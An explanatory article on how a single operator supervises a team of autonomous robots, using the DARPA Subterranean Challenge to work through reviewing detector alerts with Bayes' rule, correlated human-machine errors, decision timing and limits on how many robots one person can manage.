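# Human supervision of robot teams: how operators use AI suggestions, and where their control fails

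## What the operator of a robot team does

In human supervision of a robot team, one person, the operator, oversees several robots that navigate, search and report largely by themselves. This suits places where sending people in first would be dangerous, such as a collapsed mine or an underground station after an earthquake. The software that drives the robots also produces *suggestions*, which are outputs that propose a belief or an action and that the operator may reject. For example, the software might draw a box round a dark shape in a photograph and label it "backpack". The operator holds the *final decision* if they can accept, change or reject a suggestion before it takes effect.

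Engineers call this work *supervisory control*. A person sets goals for machines that act by themselves, watches them, and intervenes when needed. In *teleoperation*, the person steers one robot from a distance, usually with a joystick and a video picture. The difference is clearest when the radio link is poor. A teleoperated robot depends on the operator for every correction, so it can hit a wall if the video freezes. Under supervisory control, the robot makes fast corrections itself, such as braking, balancing, and going around a rock, so a slow link only limits how quickly the operator can assign tasks and learn the results.

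The DARPA Subterranean Challenge is a useful running example because communication links are nearly always poor underground. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the competition between 2019 and 2021 in a coal mine, a nuclear power station that never went into service, and finally a large cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. Teams sent robots into a course they had not seen to look for objects such as backpacks, ropes, fire extinguishers and heated mannequins representing survivors.

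### The rules of the Challenge

DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) gave each team 60 minutes for the run that decided the prizes. DARPA hid 40 objects of ten known types and accepted at most 45 reports. Each report had to include an object's type and its position, as three coordinates measured from the starting gate. A report earned one point if the type was right and the position was within 5 m of the true one in a straight line, and otherwise nothing. An estimate that was off by 3 m along a passage, 4 m across it and 1 m in height would earn no point, because its straight-line error was √(3² + 4² + 1²), or about 5.1 m.

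Only one person per team, the operator, could see the maps and images from the course or send the robots radio commands other than emergency stops. Up to four colleagues stood nearby to change batteries and make repairs. They could talk freely with the operator, but the rules barred them from seeing anything the robots had recorded on the course. Nobody could take over from the operator once the run had begun.

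DARPA capped the number of reports "to discourage false reports". Earlier rounds had allowed 40 reports for 20 objects, so a team could be wrong half the time and still score every object. The final allowed 45 reports for 40 objects, which *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes as a significant incentive to avoid false detections. In practice the cap was looser than that ratio suggests. The two best teams scored 23 points each, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), and a team with 23 correct reports could have sent 22 wrong ones within the limit. But no operator could know that in advance, and wrong reports also took time to review. CERBERUS, a consortium of universities and companies, won the tie because it sent its last successful report earlier, with more than a minute left.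 CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency, sent its last with under 30 seconds left.

### How much the operator steers

DARPA allowed teleoperation, but the rules warned that degraded radio links would probably make it unworkable. Coordinated Robotics, which had four months to prepare, used it anyway in the 2020 round, driving its robots by video one at a time (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023, *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*). The operator drove a robot in until the picture failed, backed it into radio range and left it there as a relay, then drove the next one past it.

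At the opposite extreme, *full autonomy* means the operator gives no input once the mission has started. DARPA required it in a parallel competition in simulation, where entrants submitted software and nobody could intervene during a run.

*Directed autonomy* lies between the two. The robots choose their own actions within priorities or tasks that the operator sets. Robinson and colleagues call it CSIRO Data61's most effective mode, and Chen, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments*, describe how it worked. The software breaks the mission into tasks, mostly exploring beyond an edge of the known map. For each open task, a robot computes a bid from the cost of doing it, the reward and its own past failures. All robots in radio contact run the same auction, so they arrive at the same task assignments.

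A higher-priority task comes before a lower-priority one, whatever their rewards. The operator can therefore redirect the team by marking a region on the map and raising or lowering the priority of every task inside it. One kind of region also covers all tasks further along the routes that lead through it, so the operator can favour a passage before anyone knows its length or shape. In the final, the operator suspected that a large unexplored space lay to the right of a tracked robot called Bear. He lowered the priority of tasks to the left and raised the priority of those to the right. Bear then went right and found a large cave.

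The same operator used every kind of control within the hour. Chen and colleagues give the share of running time that each ground robot spent under each:

| Robot | No operator input | Directed autonomy | Direct commands or teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat (tracked) | 65.8% | 4.1% | 30.0% |
| Bear (tracked) | 12.5% | 15.5% | 72.0% |
| Bluey (legged) | 14.1% | 72.8% | 13.1% |
| Bingo (legged) | 10.5% | 72.9% | 16.6% |

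The last column overstates how much the operator steered, because it includes waypoint commands, where he picks a spot and the robot finds its own way there. The spread between robots is still striking for a team that had built its system around autonomy.

Operators handed over this much control gradually. At the 2019 round, the team's robots could already explore by themselves, but *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (Hudson, Talbot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the operators tended to prefer setting waypoints by hand, which had been tested more. By the 2020 round, autonomous exploration was the main mode and accounted for most of the finds.

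Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado, relied on its operator less. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports five interventions in the hour, and the team came third with 18 points. Because the teams used different robots, their scores are not enough to determine how much human direction is best. That requires matched missions with and without operator control, which Robinson and colleagues later ran.

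### In the loop and on the loop

What happens when the operator does nothing is separate from how much the operator steers. An operator is *in the loop* if the machine acts only after the operator approves, and *on the loop* if it acts unless the operator stops it. If the operator is distracted, an in-the-loop process stops, while an on-the-loop process keeps running.

CSIRO Data61's operator was in the loop for reports and on the loop for movement. A detection could score only if he sent it, but a robot took up exploration tasks and carried them out unless he cancelled them, reassigned them or ranked something else higher. The team chose this split. DARPA let the base computer forward reports either automatically or with a person checking them.

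On-the-loop control also needs a working link, because nobody can stop a robot that is out of radio range. Both of the team's legged robots went out of range during the final and were fully autonomous during that time. CSIRO Data61's operator could set how long a robot might work out of contact before its software generated a task to come back and upload its data.

### Three jobs for one person

Over the hour, the operator judges what the robots have found, chooses which robot to help, and changes the plan. These jobs compete for the operator's visual attention, which is a reason to expect a limit on *fan-out*, the number of robots one operator can keep working effectively. CSIRO Data61 put the photographs in one window and the robots, tasks and map in another, so an operator absorbed in the photographs can easily miss a robot tipping over.

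The team's software therefore played an audio message identifying any robot that went into a warning or error state. A message like "Bingo has an error" is an *alert*, which signals that something needs attention but leaves open what to do about it. *Advice* names an action for the operator to take, which in this case would be something like "drive Bear to Bingo's last position". The interface that Chen and colleagues describe gave alerts and left the operator to choose a response.

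To choose well, the operator needs *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening in the mission, what it means and what is likely to follow. In the final, for example, the base station lost contact with Bingo about 20 minutes in, because Bingo had fallen and could not get up. The operator could easily see the silence in an on-screen table of the time since each robot's last message, but it was harder to tell whether Bingo had fallen or was exploring out of range. A robot that is merely out of range can bring its recordings back by itself, whereas those of a fallen robot stay underground unless another robot comes close enough to collect them. After Bluey had dropped out as well, the operator sent Bear in by waypoints as a mobile relay, leaving radio nodes along the way.

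Collecting data from stranded robots mattered a good deal to the score. Kottege and colleagues report that one robot passed near a fallen legged robot, picked up its stored data and later sent it to the base station. The team used that data to make its last successful report, seconds before time ran out.

After the event, the operator called the interface effective and said he had not felt limited when directing the robots at a high level. Alerts he had missed while a robot was out of range played when it reconnected, and he came to use them as a sign that contact was back, although they were not designed for that. In their list of things to improve in their own design, Chen and colleagues note that the screen gave no reasons for a robot's choice of task, so the operator had to guess. The region he drew also sometimes did not cover the whole area he had in mind, and robots then took tasks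 he had not intended.

### One detection, from camera to score

Suppose one of CSIRO Data61's robots passes a backpack in a tunnel. Its cameras send images to a detector, machine-learning software that the team had trained on more than 30,000 pictures, about 9,000 of which showed none of the objects it looks for. The detector marks part of an image and labels it "backpack". A lidar measures the distance to the backpack with a laser, and the software combines distance and direction to place it on the map. The image, label and position go to the base station together, immediately if there is a link and otherwise once the data are back in range.

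The detection then appears in a list in the operator's review window, with its position on a map. Robinson and colleagues describe how the operator looks at the image and the location and checks that they agree. If the photograph shows a pack against a wall but the marker sits in the middle of a wide hall, the position is suspect even though the label is right. The operator sends the reports that pass this check and rejects the rest. Team MARBLE's screen also let its operator correct the type or position before sending.

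DARPA's server returned the result within about a second. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes how, in the earlier rounds, an object's marker on Team CERBERUS's map changed from cyan to green for a valid report or red for an invalid one, which helped the operator keep track of the objects. After a failure the operator could try again with a better position, but this used up another report from the allowance. Reporting an object that had already scored also used one up, so the operator's check included looking for duplicates. An operator who had just learned that a reported "rope" was not a rope could be warier of the next one, but rescuers in a real mine would not get this feedback.

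### Why the detectors raised so many false alarms

A detector rates each candidate, and the team sets the threshold above which a candidate counts as a detection. A high threshold keeps out cables that look like ropes, but it also loses real ropes in dust or shadow. Detectors make more errors in places unlike those in their training pictures, and nobody could photograph the course beforehand. Robinson and colleagues explain that the team had to accept a high rate of false alarms to find enough of the real objects. This is a sensible trade when a person checks the detections, because the operator needs only a glance to check a false alarm, while an object the detector misses never reaches the list.

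Several robots with low detection thresholds, each passing the same objects repeatedly, would list more detections than the operator could review. Raising the threshold would have shortened the list, but the robots would have missed some real objects. CSIRO Data61 instead had each robot track the objects it had already detected and treat a new detection in the same place as the same object.

An earlier version of this tracking, used in the 2020 round, worked badly. Each robot located objects using its own running estimate of how far it had moved, which drifted over time. After enough drift, the software could mistake a new object for an old one and never report it. To guard against this, the team deleted an object from the tracker's memory after 30 seconds without a sighting, or once the robot was more than 30 m away. But the robot then detected the same objects again whenever it came back.

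For the final, the tracker placed objects on the robots' shared map, which the software corrects whenever a robot recognises a place that any of them has visited before. The tracker could now keep an object indefinitely, and once one robot had found it, the tracker also filtered out repeat reports from the others. This tracking removes repeats but doesn't correct misidentifications, so a cable mistaken for a rope still reaches the operator, only less often.

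Sometimes the detector was right, but the object in the picture was too dark or too small for the operator to be sure. The tracker would have held back every later picture as a duplicate, so Kottege and colleagues had the robots send another whenever they detected the object from at least 1 m closer than before. All pictures of one object carried the same identification number, and the operator could scroll through them before deciding.

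The image detector rarely found phones because they were so small, and an ordinary camera cannot photograph carbon dioxide. For these, the screen showed only markers where a robot had picked up a Wi-Fi signal or a gas reading, and how strong each was. The operator inferred the source's location from the pattern of markers and placed it on the map himself, or sent a robot to take more readings.

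## How to combine a machine's report with the operator's own evidence

An operator who opens a picture with a box labelled "backpack" knows roughly how rare backpacks are on the course, has some idea how often the detector errs, and can look at the picture. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, gives the correct way to combine all of this. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 on a target mean one chance that it is there for every four that it is not, or a probability of 20%. For a single image, the rule is:

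odds after both = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the machine's report × likelihood ratio of the operator's observation, given that report

The *prior odds* are the odds before any report. A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if there is a target, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. The likelihood ratio of a detector's alert is its *hit rate* (the share of images with a target that it flags) divided by its *false-alarm rate* (the share of images without a target that it flags). Most of the practical difficulty comes from the words "given that report" at the end of the formula, which are easy to overlook.

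### Twenty targets in a thousand images

Suppose a robot team sends back 1,000 images, 20 of which show a target. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 18 of the 20 targets and 98 of the other 980 images, so 18 of its 116 alerts are true, or about 16%. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The prior odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, and an alert has a likelihood ratio of 90/10 = 9, so the odds that an alert is true are 9 to 49, which equals 18 to 98.

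The 10% false-alarm rate is the share of images without a target that the detector flags. Because those images are so much more common than images with a target, 84% of the alerts here are false. Lowering the detector's threshold so that it misses fewer targets makes an even larger share of alerts false. If its scores follow the usual bell curves, the same detector set to catch 97% of targets would also flag about 25% of the other images, and only 7% of its alerts would be true. An operator who doesn't know where the team set the threshold cannot tell how likely an alert is to be true.

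Now the operator looks at the 116 alerts and accepts 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. On average that leaves 14.4 true alerts and 4.9 false ones, so an accepted alert is true 75% of the time. The same result follows from the likelihood ratio of the operator's acceptance, 80/5 = 16, which raises the odds that an alert is true from 9/49 to about 2.9 to 1. But the operator also rejects, on average, 3.6 of the 18 targets that the detector found.

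The absence of a flag is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 10/90, which lowers the odds of a target from 1:49 to 1:441. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use this update to model a person reviewing the output of a weapon system that proposes targets. They show that a rational operator needs stronger evidence for unflagged items than for flagged ones. In the example, the operator's own evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 98/18, or 5.4, to make a target more likely than not in a flagged image, and above 441 in an unflagged one. An operator whose evidence has a likelihood ratio of 16 should therefore conclude that a backpack is probably present if the detector flagged the image and probably absent if it did not.

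A box on a picture shows the operator only a yes or a no, which loses some of what the detector measured. Douer and Meyer give an upper limit on the combined sensitivity of two independent observers, √(d′₁² + d′₂²). Each observer's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between its average reading with a target and without one, in standard deviations. The detector and operator in the example have sensitivities of about 2.6 and 2.5, so together they could reach 3.6, but only if the operator saw the detector's score and weighed it correctly.

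### When the operator makes the same mistakes

The 75% figure holds only if the detector's false alarms are no harder for the operator to judge than other images without a target. They may well be harder, since a cable that looks enough like a rope to set off the detector can also mislead the operator. If the operator accepts 25% of the false alarms, the accepted alerts include 24.5 false ones and 14.4 true ones, so an accepted alert is true only 37% of the time.

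| Review of the 116 alerts | True alerts accepted | False alarms accepted | Share of accepted alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Operator accepts 5% of false alarms | 14.4 | 4.9 | 75% |
| Operator accepts 25% of false alarms | 14.4 | 24.5 | 37% |
| Operator accepts 80% of false alarms | 14.4 | 78.4 | 16% |

A second look helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the machine's. In the last row, the operator accepts false alarms as readily as true ones, so the second look has a likelihood ratio of 1. It adds no information and still loses a fifth of the targets.

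Testing the operator alone would not reveal the problem. An operator who wrongly accepts 5% of the 980 images without a target makes 49 mistakes. If those mistakes are spread evenly, about 5 of them are among the detector's 98 false alarms. In the 37% case, half of the 49 are. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this overlap as the covariance between human and machine errors, which is positive when the two are wrong together more often than they would be by chance. In the 37% case, the covariance on images without a target is 0.025 − (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.02. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, which is fairly modest but enough to halve the reliability of the accepted alerts.

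How much real operators' errors overlap with their detectors' has to be measured, and the available figures come from outside robotics. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people and language models made positively correlated errors in forecasting, with a fairly strong correlation on one set of questions and a more modest one on another. Prompting the model to argue against the human view, or to rely on different information, did not reliably break the correlation. Forecasting is very different from checking photographs of a mine, though. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team and warn that findings may not carry over from one type to another.

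A second look is still useful despite the overlap, since 37% is better than 16%. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that a person using an algorithm can outperform either one alone, even when both do worse on the same kind of case. But the operator gains most from evidence that the detector did not use. The detector labels an image from its pixels alone, so a closer photograph helps, as does checking the marker's position on the map.

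### When to send a report

A probability doesn't settle whether to send the report, because that also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the cost of missing a real target, F the cost of a false report, and p the probability that the target is real. Holding the report back has an expected cost of pM, and sending it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The operator should send it when the first is larger, which means when

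p > F / (F + M)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for sending an alert is 50%, so the operator should send an accepted alert in the 75% case and hold it back in the 37% case. If missing a survivor is nine times as bad as sending rescuers to an empty spot, the threshold is 10%. Even an unreviewed alert, with a 16% chance of being true, is above that. The operator's review is still useful because an alert the operator rejects has only about a 4% chance of being true and can be dropped.

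The people who set the detector's threshold may weigh these costs differently from the operator. Douer and Meyer find that a rational operator then relies less on the detector, even if it is more sensitive than the operator. In one of their calculations, the detector is three times as sensitive. The operator's share in determining the outcome is under 10% when the detector's threshold reflects the same weighing of costs as the operator's, but 40–50% when the two thresholds differ more than tenfold.

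An operator who ignores overlapping errors can do worse with the detector than without it. Suppose a correct report earns one point and a false one loses a point, so a report is worth sending only if it is more than 50% likely to be true. Working alone through all 1,000 images, the operator would pick out 16 real targets and 49 false ones. An operator who knew that each pick had a 25% chance of being right would send nothing and score zero. With the detector, an operator who treats the overlapping errors as independent believes each accepted alert is 75% likely to be true and sends all of them. About 14 are right and 25 are wrong, for a loss of around 10 points.

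Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that a machine can make a person's decisions worse even when its signal is informative. They model the effect of assistance as the information the machine adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for misusing it. The person in their model always makes the same error, *correlation neglect*, which means counting twice the evidence that person and machine share. If they share little evidence, the person still gains from the machine's help. If they share a moderate amount, a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one makes up for the double counting. If they share a lot, the pair is never the best choice: the person should work alone until the machine is good enough to work alone. These results come from a mathematical model, although Amin and colleagues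 cite experiments in which people did neglect correlation between their sources.

A cap on reports, like the one in the Subterranean Challenge, raises the threshold for a different reason. Each report uses up a place that a better candidate could have taken. If the best use of that place elsewhere is worth L, the operator should send a report only when pM − (1 − p)F > L, which gives

p > (F + L) / (F + M)

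Under DARPA's rules a wrong report scored nothing but lost no points, so F was close to zero apart from the time the report took. Because the number of reports was capped, the best policy was to send the detections most likely to be right first, until the cap was reached. Without a cap, it would have been best to send every detection with any chance of being right.

Overlapping errors lower the expected score more when the cap on reports is tighter. Suppose the operator in the worked example can send 45 reports and uses any left over for alerts they had rejected. The expected score is 15.4 targets if they accept 5% of the false alarms and 14.7 if they accept 25%. With a cap of 20, the scores are 14.4 and 7.4.

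Ranking also assumes that all the candidates are available at once. In a live mission they arrive over the hour, so the operator has to guess how good the later ones will be. A doubtful detection may not be worth a report early on, but almost any detection is worth sending in the last minute, because an unused report is worth nothing once the mission ends.

### Operators as sensors for the robots

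Operators can also give information to the robots. An operator who sees a bag on a security camera, or recognises a kind of rock, knows something that would help the robots search. In *Bayesian Multicategorical Soft Data Fusion for Human–Robot Collaboration* (2013), Nisar Ahmed, Mark Campbell and a colleague describe software that uses such knowledge by treating the operator's sentence as a reading from an imprecise sensor.

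The robots keep a map of the probability that the target is in each place, and the software updates it by the same rule whether the evidence is an operator's remark or a robot's search. For example, three tunnels, A, B and C, might start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The operator says that the target is "near the shaft", which is closest to B. The software uses earlier data to estimate how likely a person would be to say this if the target were in each tunnel: 10% for A, 60% for B and 30% for C. It multiplies each tunnel's probability by the matching figure and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives 17%, 62% and 21%. A robot then searches B and detects nothing. If its detector finds a target 80% of the time when there is one and reports nothing 80% of the time when there is none, the software multiplies B's probability by 0.2 and the others by 0.8. After rescaling,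 the probabilities are 32%, 29% and 39%, so the robot heads for C.

The hard part is working out what people mean by words such as "near". In *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*, Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025) asked 56 people whether phrases such as "next to" or "in front of" described marked points on maps of Bangkok and Washington. They used the answers to train a neural network to predict how likely each phrase was to describe any point on a new map. For a building with several entrances, it marked a separate likely area in front of each one. On average, the network was about as accurate as rules written by experts and made fewer extreme errors.

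They then ran 150 simulated searches for a suspicious bag. A person watched security cameras and typed remarks, about a third of which contained a typing error, while a simulated robot searched with its own camera. The robot needed 1,054 steps on average when it used both sources, 2,021 with its camera alone and 1,804 with the remarks alone. Every combined search succeeded within 4,043 steps, whereas searches with the camera alone took up to 8,300, and some with the remarks alone had not succeeded after 10,000. However, the display helped the person by marking the bag's position whenever a security camera covered it. The person could therefore be vague about where the bag was but could hardly mistake something else for it.

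Wakayama and Ahmed (2021), in *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing*, allow for that mistake. In their simulation, a rover on Mars looks for four particular rock specimens while an astronaut in orbit reports what the rover's and a drone's cameras show. The astronaut is also simulated, with a false-positive rate of 10% for the rover's camera and 20% for the drone's, and often names the mineral without giving the specimen's size or shape. Each method had 20 runs:

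| How the rover treats the astronaut's reports | Runs that found all four specimens | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them and uses its own detector | 0 | 2.4 |
| Trusts every report | 0 | 1.4 |
| Gives them a fixed weight | 14 | 3.4 |
| Commits to the likeliest reading of each report | 5 | 2.15 |
| Weighs every reading, including that the report is false | 19 | 3.95 |

Trusting every report was worse than ignoring the human, because a wrong report can remove almost all the probability from the specimen's true location, and multiplying in later evidence takes a long time to restore it. The best method keeps part of the old probability map. For a single target, if the software estimates the probability that a report is false as γ, the new map is γ times the old map plus (1 − γ) times the map as updated by the report. The true location then keeps some probability, so the map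 can recover if the rover goes to the reported place and finds nothing.

The software sets γ by comparing the report with the current map, so it gives a surprising report less weight. This is sensible, but it means the software can fairly easily accept a false report from an operator who shares the robots' mistaken belief. In one run, two of the astronaut's reports were false. The software gave the one that clashed with the map a 41% chance of being false, but gave the one that agreed with it only 12%. Wakayama and Ahmed also gave the software the wrong false-positive rate for the astronaut. Too low a rate reduced the number of successful searches, while too high a rate did much less harm.

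Robots can ask the operator for information instead of waiting to be told. *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (2018) describes software that plans a robot's route and its questions to the operator together, so that it asks about the places where an answer would help most.

These methods treat the operator's word as evidence, which the software may discount, rather than as an instruction. An operator who wants tunnel B searched whatever the map shows needs to raise its priority or send a robot there. The methods also generally assume that the human's and the robot's observations are independent once the target's position is fixed, so they may count shared evidence twice. The security cameras in the bag search were separate from the robot's own, but if an operator looks at a detector's photograph and then enters "backpack near the junction",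 the software updates the map twice from the same image.

### Judging against the clock

The worked example gave the operator fixed hit and false-alarm rates, as though a glance were as good as a long look. Psychologists usually model the effect of time as *evidence accumulation*. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a running total x moves up or down as the person looks:

dx = μ dt + σ dW

The first term is a steady drift towards the right answer, and the second is random noise. The drift rate μ is larger for a clear picture than for a murky one. The model is closely related to Bayes' rule, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, and each moment of looking adds a little to the total. The starting point is σ²/(2μ) times the natural logarithm of the prior odds.

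*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) builds a complete system around this model. Its case study sets μ to 0.3 and σ to 1, with time in arbitrary units. With these values, the operator's evidence for a flagged image from the worked example, with its odds of 18 to 98, starts at −2.8. If the target is real, the operator needs to look for about 9 units of time, on average, to reach even odds, compared with about 34 for an unflagged image.

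If a deadline forces a decision, the operator decides by whether the total is above or below zero. The operator's chance of recognising a real target in a flagged image is 6% after 2 units of time, 28% after 5, 52% after 10, 76% after 20 and 93% after 40. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) describes the same S-shaped rise and an older formula that also produces it. When there is a queue, this shape affects how the operator should divide time between images. Spending 40 units on one real target yields 0.9 recognitions on average. Spending 5 units on each of eight targets yields 2.2, but spending 2 units on each of twenty yields only 1.2, because the operator never looks long enough to overcome the poor starting odds.

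Without a deadline, the operator stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. Wider limits make decisions slower but more accurate. With the same settings and even starting odds, decisions take 7 units on average and are wrong 14% of the time with limits of ±3, compared with 15 units and 5% with limits of ±5. The right limits depend on how much harm a delay does compared with an error.

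Researchers have applied these models to people working with robots and vehicles. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) describes earlier work that used a drift-diffusion model to estimate when people steering small drones would act. The drift depended on how far the drone was from its goal. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a paper on behaviour in traffic, cites a similar model of drivers deciding to take over from an automated vehicle.

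In the system that Srivastava and colleagues propose, a drone visits several regions and sends back evidence, and the operator decides whether each region shows an anomaly. Software suggests how long to spend on each item, based on its importance and the queue behind it. A second program treats the operator's decisions as fallible data. It keeps a score for each region and adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio after each decision, but the score can't fall below zero. With the 80% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate from the worked example, each "anomaly" decision would add 2.8 and each "nothing there" would subtract 1.6. In their case study, the program declares an anomaly at a score of 5, so two "anomaly" decisions in a row would be enough. A third program sends the drone more often to regions with high scores.

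They then let the operator's condition change the calculation:

- *Fatigue* lowers the drift rate, so a tired operator needs longer to reach the same accuracy. The fatigue model takes off about 1% of effectiveness per hour awake, before allowing for the time of day.
- *Forgetting* shrinks what the operator remembers about a region towards even odds. If half of an 80% belief fades, on the logarithmic scale, 67% is left.
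- *Workload* affects how quickly the operator starts on an item, with delays growing when they are too busy or too idle. In the case study, the software suggests a rest once the operator has been busy for more than 85% of recent time.

Memory can fail within a single decision. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (2018) represents this with a "leaky" running total of evidence, which loses some of the earlier evidence as new evidence comes in. The paper leaves out boredom because its authors found no well-tested model of it.

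The full system has run only in simulation, with a simulated operator, and Srivastava and colleagues list an experimental test as future work. One of its assumptions also fits search missions badly. They use a rule from neuroscience research on detecting changes, which never lets the operator's belief in an anomaly drop below 50%, but only 2% of images in the worked example show a target. An operator who started each image at 50% and had a likelihood ratio of 16 would be 94% sure of a target after a positive look, while the correct probability would be 75% even for a flagged image.

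### Assumptions that real operators break

Douer and Meyer assume that the operator is rational and knows the detector's hit and false-alarm rates, and that these rates stay the same throughout the mission. On an unfamiliar course, nobody knows the rates in advance, and operators learn only slowly from scoring feedback. If 7 of an operator's first 10 reports are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 35% to 93%, which includes both the 37% and the 75% from the worked example.

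Having an operator check the picture also doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. The operator usually sees the detector's label before forming a view, and the label can change what they see. This is one cause of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against contrary evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag. The operator then repeats some of the detector's errors, including ones they would have caught if they had seen the picture without the label.

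Srivastava and colleagues assume that the operator trusts the software and spends exactly the time it suggests on each item. They acknowledge that a real operator may sometimes ignore the suggestion, and propose modelling this as a random event. They also suggest slipping test items into the queue and using the answers to update the estimates of the operator's performance. The choice of test items is crucial if a team wants to know how far its operator's errors overlap with the detector's. Ordinary pictures without a target would show the same 5% error rate in both versions of the worked example. Forty pictures that had already set off a false alarm would reveal the difference, because the operator would wrongly accept about 2 of them in one version and 10 in the other.

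## The view that operator attention sets the limit

In the 2000s a group of researchers built a theory of robot teams around the competition for the operator's attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich call full autonomy "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal", because people want machines that do what they ask, when they ask it. Someone therefore has to keep giving instructions, and a good robot gets a lot done for each minute of that person's attention. Even if a team adds more robots, its one operator can still solve only one hard problem at a time.

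### How many robots one person can keep working

Robots usually do worse the longer the operator ignores them. A robot with orders to drive 50 m will get there and stop, or run into a rock on the way. *Neglect time* is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the operator needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. Suppose these are 120 s and 30 s. One cycle of work and attention lasts 150 s and takes 30 s of the operator's time, or a fifth. Olsen and Goodrich call this share the *robot attention demand*. Five such robots would fill the operator's time completely, which gives the formula for fan-out:

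fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (120 + 30) / 30 = 5

The operator attends to each robot in turn and returns to the first just as its 120 s run out, which leaves no time for anything else. If checking photographs takes 40% of the operator's time, the remaining 60% is enough for only three robots.

Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the fan-out to nine, but in practice improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders would take the operator so long that the robot would need more attention overall. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but in most missions the robot gets no more done.

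Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first placed simulated robots at random points, gave them random goals and timed how long they ran before they arrived or stopped making progress. These times were much longer than those in actual use. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and gave short, safe goals to robots they did not trust. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to *activity time*, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command, and divided it by the interaction time to get fan-out. If a robot keeps moving while the operator deals with it, as a car does, the activity time in the example is 150 s and the fan-out is still 5. If it stands still until the new command arrives, the activity time is 120 s and the fan-out is 4.

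Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. They expected choosing and recalling to take longer in a bigger team. If so, each added robot slightly increases the interaction time for all the others.

### Robots that wait

The formula works only if robots need help one at a time. In practice two may need it together, so that one has to wait, or the operator may not notice that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this *wait time* to the cost of each interaction:

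fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

With a wait of 30 s, the example gives 120/60 + 1 = 3.

This treats waiting as if it used up the operator's attention. That is reasonable for time the operator loses finding out which robot is in trouble. But it counts queueing time twice, because while one robot waits, the operator is busy with another, whose interaction time is already in the sum. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

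To measure the waits, they had 12 people supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. The drones flew their routes by themselves, and the operators replanned them when something changed. Groups of three people used different planning displays:

- a table of times, from which the operator gave the orders to arm and fire;
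- a coloured timeline with the same information;
- the timeline with suggestions for easing busy periods;
- the timeline with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 s.

Waits in a queue averaged 35 s, and waits caused by problems the operator had not noticed averaged 264 s. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Adding the waits to the formula cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The smallest cut was for the display that armed and fired by itself. This is good evidence for the attention view, because the software did much of the work there and the operators still lost over a third of their capacity, partly by failing to notice problems.

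People who received suggestions did badly. They kept adjusting the schedule to remove predicted busy periods and overlooked drones that already needed help, and their estimated capacity fell below the four drones they were supervising. But only three people used each display, and Cummings and Mitchell had to infer from mouse activity what operators had noticed. If a drone needed help and the operator was not using the mouse, they counted the problem as unnoticed, even though the operator might have been thinking about it.

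### Experiments with larger teams

If attention is the limit, adding robots should help until the operator is fully occupied and then stop helping. Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008) found roughly this in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, using a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. Performance improved when the team grew from four robots to eight and got worse when it grew from eight to twelve, while workload rose at both steps. They consider this consistent with earlier studies that put the limit for direct human control at 8–12 robots. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) describe the same rise and fall for the full task in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*. They also split the task into exploring and looking for victims to see how each part scaled.

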